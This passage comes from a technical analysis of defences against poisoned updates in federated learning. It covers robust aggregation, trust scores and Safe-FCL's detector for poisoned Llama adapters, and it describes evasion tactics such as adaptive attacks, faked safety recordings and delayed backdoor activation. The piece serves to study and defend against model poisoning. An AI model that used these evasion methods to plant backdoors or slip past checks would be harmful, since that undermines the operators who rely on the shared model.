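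*SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that most guarantees for robust rules assume that honest updates cluster tightly, which they don't when data are skewed. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing such rules, includes methods that make updates more alike before the server applies a rule. Nearest-neighbour mixing averages each update with those closest to it, and bucketing averages updates in groups. Both should help when all operators differ somewhat. They are less likely to preserve a discovery made by only one operator, because averaging dilutes it and the rule may then discard what is left.

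### Results on skewed data

*FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) tested several rules on small photographs in ten classes. Ten simulated participants held skewed data, and three of them were malicious. These three sent small changes based on the Little Is Enough attack, reversed their honest updates, or replaced them with large random noise. The table shows the final model's accuracy. Guessing would give 10%.

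| Rule | Small changes | Reversed updates | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| Median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 47.2% | 9.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
| FedTether | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

Plain averaging failed completely against noise, which is reason enough not to use it without a defense. The trimmed mean also failed, probably because the server trimmed too few values. Dropping the three highest and three lowest would have left only values within the range of the honest ones.

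The small changes did more harm to the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum than to plain averaging. Al-Masri blames the rules' tendency to discard honest but unusual updates. Skewed data cannot be the whole explanation, because the median reached 71.3% on the same kind of data when the attackers sent noise. The attackers may also have moved the median by changing which honest values were in the middle. Suppose seven honest participants propose −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three attackers all propose 0.3. The mean rises from 0 to 0.09, but the median rises from 0 to 0.15. The median can move further when the honest values differ more.

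FedTether measures each update's squared distance from the median and reduces the update's weight only if that distance is far outside the usual range. Otherwise, it gives the same result as federated averaging. This explains why it matched plain averaging against small changes, where it removed little. It would not solve the problem of the lone operator, because with the published settings, the update of 2 in the earlier example would be about 80 times the threshold and get practically no weight.

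Other recent tests found that older rules can fail badly on skewed data. In *ProDiGy* (2025), which also had three malicious participants out of ten, the older rules' worst-case accuracy was often no better than guessing. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) reports that some rules fell to about 1% accuracy on photographs in 100 classes, the same as guessing. The paper's own method learns how much weight to give each participant. When malicious participants flipped labels, its accuracy fell by only five percentage points as the share of attackers rose from 10% to 40%, but by 11 points when the data were more skewed.

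In *FedReason* (2026), FLTrust scored 86.2% under label flipping, plain averaging 78.9%, the median and the trimmed mean 71–72%, and Krum 52.7%. Krum did badly partly because it keeps only one update per round, which excludes six of the seven honest participants.

*FedReason* shows how testing each participant's model on the server's own data can separate attackers from honest participants with skewed data. Three attackers' models scored 5.6%, 7.6% and 13.4%, while the model of one such honest participant scored 37.6%. A check that instead compared each update with the average of the others wrongly flagged all seven honest participants, because three very large malicious updates dominated the average.

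These papers propose new methods, so their authors had a reason to choose tests in which older methods do badly. But their findings are similar, and *FedReason* reports that FLTrust worked better than the paper's own method against label flipping. None of these results comes from agents' traces, which may be more skewed than the images used in the tests.

Robust rules also did badly in an experiment with language models. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 with ten participants, three of them malicious. On one mix of data, a rule-based check rated about 60% of answers safe under Multi-Krum, while MD-Judge rated only 15–21% safe. Under the trimmed mean, the figures were about 52% and 11%. The server picked only three participants per round, too few for Multi-Krum to work as designed, so these rules may not fail as badly in a cohort of 25.

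### Attackers who know the defence

The attackers in Al-Masri's experiment did not coordinate or adapt to the aggregation rule. *FoggyTrust* (2026) describes an adaptive attack by Fang and others, which searches for an update that exploits the rule in use to move the model as directly as possible against the direction of honest updates. The attack severely degraded models that used Krum or the trimmed mean.

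*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports adaptive attacks that broke every existing defence in its evaluation, including limits on update length. Combining defences did not solve the problem. Some combinations that block large updates from a few attackers remain vulnerable to small updates from many.

Al-Masri argues that an attacker who stays below FedTether's threshold can do only limited harm, because its update is no further from the median than an unusual honest update. This is plausible for one attacker in one round. But many small changes can build up over 100 rounds, and attackers who work together can move the median. Al-Masri leaves such attacks to future work.

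A median protects well against a single compromised operator if honest operators have similar data. In a cohort of 25, one attacker can move the median only from halfway between the two middle honest values to one of those values. The median protects much less well against several colluding operators, and it does little against an outsider whose emails affect every operator's update in the same way.

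### Trust scores for participants

A server can also weight updates by each participant's past behaviour. In a simple version, the server rates every new update, for example by its agreement with the median or its performance on a test set, and keeps a moving average uₖ for participant k:

uₖ ← γuₖ + (1 − γ) × rating of the newest update

Each participant's weight in the average is its score, uₖ, divided by the sum of all participants' scores. If the server also weights by data, it first multiplies each uₖ by that participant's number of examples.

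This trust score describes a participant's updates, so a federation should keep it separate from the trust scores of the participant's agents.

A participant can earn trust before misusing it, just as an agent can. Suppose ten participants each have a score of 1, γ is 0.9, and one starts sending poisoned updates that the server rates 0. Its weight falls from 10% to 9.1% after the first poisoned update and to 3.7% after the tenth. Over those ten rounds, it still has about 60% of the influence it would have had without trust scores, even though the server recognised every poisoned update. A participant's record should therefore only be able to reduce its weight, and a clearly harmful update should get no weight, however good that record is.

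If the rating measures agreement with others, the operator that first meets a new attack also loses influence in later rounds.

Jamshidi and colleagues' detector of attacks on connected devices weights each participant by a trust score, which is about 1 divided by the participant's training error, smoothed over time. The participants train a small shared model that maps measurements of network traffic to embeddings of attack descriptions. Each embedding is the average of those produced by three language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B). The detector can match traffic to a type of attack that was missing from the training data by finding the nearest embedding.

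The full system correctly classified 82.8% of previously unseen attacks, compared with 77.1% without trust scores. Its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.86. The paper reports no experiment with malicious participants, so these figures do not show that the scores protect against poisoning.

Participants could easily manipulate the scores because they report their own errors. Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes honest reporting. If nine participants report an error of 0.1 and an attacker claims 0.001, the attacker gets 92% of the weight. Smoothing with a γ of 0.9 would reduce this only to 86% in the first round.

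Even the gain of 5.7 percentage points is doubtful. The paper uses entropy, which is highest when all weights are equal, to measure how unevenly the server distributed its trust. Entropy apparently fell by only 0.00024 over six rounds, which would mean the weights typically differed from equal weights by about 2%. Such small differences could hardly have caused the improvement. The paper also reports average cosine similarities of 1.47 and 1.12, although a cosine cannot exceed 1.

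### Safe-FCL's learned detector

Safe-FCL is the defence that Ma and colleagues developed for their experiment with poisoned Llama adapters. It learns what malicious updates look like from labelled examples and works in four steps:

1. A participant's data is divided into batches, and the system records how the adapter changes as it trains on each one. A detector marks each recorded change as suspicious or not.
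2. If the share of suspicious changes is ρ, the participant gets a safety score of s = (1 − ρ)^η, where η sets how harshly the score falls.
3. The server multiplies the participant's number of examples by s to get its weight. If the average score of the cohort is too low, the server skips the round.
4. For each part of the model, the server measures how far the participant's update differs from past updates in size and direction. It multiplies that part of the update by exp[−λ(1 − s)D], where D is the difference and λ sets the strength.

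Suppose three participants have equally many examples and trust scores of 1, 1 and 0.2. The third participant gets a weight of 9% instead of 33%. If λ is 1 and D is 2 for one part of the model, that part of its update shrinks by another four fifths, to an effective weight of about 2%.

The table shows the share of safe answers after training on all four subjects.

| Defence | Rule-based check | MD-Judge |
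|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 53.8% | 52.6% |
| LASA, which filters updates layer by layer | 57.6% | 55.7% |
| FLAME, which groups and clips updates and adds noise | 59.3% | 58.3% |
| Safe-FedLLM, best version | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Safe-FCL | 92.5% | 96.0% |

Safe-FCL and Safe-FedLLM, which both use a learned detector, did far better than the general filters. Safe-FCL beat Safe-FedLLM by less than one percentage point, and by slightly more when the subjects came in a different order.

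The main limit is that the detector learned from labelled examples of malicious updates, and a real federation would have no examples of an undiscovered attack. The detector still classified 96.6% of updates correctly on a new subject, discrimination. But the malicious participants there again trained on harmful answers, so this result does not show that the detector can recognise a backdoor or another new kind of attack.

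The experiment also measured only whether answers were safe. A model that refused every request could score very well, so it is unclear how useful the protected model remained.

The method appears from its formulas to have another weakness. The safety score is calculated from the recorded changes, which are separate from the update that the server adds to the model. The server cannot see participants' data, so a malicious participant could presumably record its changes on harmless data and then send a poisoned update. Its safety score would be 1, and the factor in the fourth step would also be 1 however unusual the update was. Ma and colleagues did not test this attack.

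### Hidden updates are harder to check

Safe-FCL, Krum, the median and FLTrust all need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Kale calls for each federation to choose one of three approaches and record the choice in the task configuration.

**Hiding updates and testing the aggregate.** When individual updates are hidden, the server can access only their total. It can still test the new model and reject the round if the model gets worse, but it cannot identify whose update caused the problem. If all operators take part in every round, a persistent attacker could have every round rejected and stop the training.

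**Letting a trusted party inspect updates.** A trusted party can use any of the rules above and investigate unusual updates. But it can also try to reconstruct private data from those updates, and so can anyone who breaks into its systems. An independent auditor is a better choice than the platform company, which may profit from what it learns about operators.

**Proving limited facts about hidden updates.** A participant can prove a fact about its update, such as that its length is within the limit, without revealing the update. Kale suggests adapting Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions, which the IETF's research arm is developing for private statistics. In these schemes, a participant typically splits its data into random-looking shares for two or more servers, which check the proof together. The data stay hidden as long as the servers do not pool their shares.

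These functions suit small measurements, but an update may contain millions of numbers. Kale leaves open whether existing versions can handle such updates or LoRA adapters. It also gives no measurements of the overhead of the proofs or protected hardware, so an operator cannot judge from the draft whether the third approach is practical.

A norm proof is useful against attackers who scale up their updates, but it shows only length. If an honest update is (0.6, 0.8), its exact opposite, (−0.6, −0.8), has the same length of 1 and passes the same proof. The proof also cannot show that:

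- the update came from training on real traces
- the labels on those traces were correct
- the participant reported its number of examples honestly
- two participants have different owners

More elaborate methods apply a robust rule to hidden updates. *PRoVeFL* does this for Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, and makes the result verifiable. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) reports that, in tests on images, its protected version was about as robust as existing methods at different levels of skew. But hiding the updates worsens the lone-operator problem, because nobody can examine a discarded update to see whether it contained a new attack.

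Grouping is a simpler compromise. The server could divide a cohort of 25 at random into five groups of five, use secure aggregation within each group and take the median of the five totals. One attacker could then corrupt only one total. However, each operator would be hidden among five participants instead of 25. If each operator added noise of 0.4, as in the earlier example, a group's total would have noise of 0.9 instead of 2.

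Protected hardware can also run checks without letting the server's owner see the updates. Participants can use it too, for remote attestation, in which the hardware provides evidence of which software is running. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) reports that an attestation-based defence reduced the success of targeted attacks to zero in all its tests, while Krum failed to reduce it even when data were not skewed. Attestation makes it much harder for a participant to write a malicious update directly, but it would not have prevented the poisoning in the previous section, where the shop ran approved software on traces that contained an attacker's false note.

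### Labels, release tests and rollback

Kale writes that robust aggregation "is not a substitute for model evaluation". A federation needs checks that do not depend on recognising a bad update.

Defenses against poisoned updates start with the labels. If an operator records where each label came from, it can trace the labels from a source that turns out to be unreliable. For example, if an automated judge accepted false approval notes in emails, the operator can find all the episodes it labelled, correct the labels, and leave doubtful episodes out of later rounds. Without the record, the operator would have to recheck its whole dataset.

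Before a release, the federation should test the detector separately on each kind of attack, including some missing from training. Overall accuracy can hide a blind spot, as the example of hijacked tool calls showed. With 20 test cases of one attack, a detector that normally catches 90% would catch about 18. If poisoning had reduced the detection rate to 50%, it would catch about 10, and the testers would notice. But a drop to 80%, or 16 cases, could easily be chance.

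The test cases should be secret, because a malicious participant could otherwise train its update to pass them. Even a secret test will probably miss a backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger. They can try likely triggers, such as reference numbers, approval notes and the names of particular banks or tools.

Each operator can then introduce a new detector in stages. The operator first runs the new version alongside the old one without letting it block anything, and staff review the cases where the two disagree. This would reveal a sudden rise in false alarms about one company's agents, but an attacker could keep a backdoor hidden by waiting until the new version is in full use. The old detector, or a simple fixed rule, should therefore continue to check the most harmful actions.

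A local override limits the damage if poisoning succeeds. For example, a shop could require a person to approve any refund to a new bank account, whatever risk score the detector gives. Operators should be free to add such restrictions, but a person should also have to approve the release of any payment the detector has blocked. Otherwise, an attacker could target the override instead of the detector.

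If an operator discovers poisoning after release, the federation has to return to an earlier version of the model. Kale recommends that the model registry keep the information needed to do so, and that each release record which training rounds it includes, how it performed in tests and who approved it. If the federation has also kept the intermediate versions, testers who know the trigger can check them for the backdoor. If the backdoor stays in the model after it first appears, they can halve the range with each test and find which of 100 rounds introduced it in seven tests.

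Participation records may help to identify the attacker, even if secure aggregation hid the individual updates. Suppose the backdoor became stronger in three particular rounds, each with a random cohort of 25 out of 250 operators. The attacker took part in all three, and the chance that at least one innocent operator also did is only about 22%. If every operator takes part in every round, the records can't help to distinguish the attacker from the others.

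Rollback also discards the work of honest participants. If the poisoning began in round 40 and someone notices it in round 70, the federation loses 31 rounds of training. Repeating those rounds uses more of the privacy budget, just as retraining does after an operator leaves. Under Kale's settings, the final ε would rise from 2.9 to about 3.3, exceeding the budget of 3.
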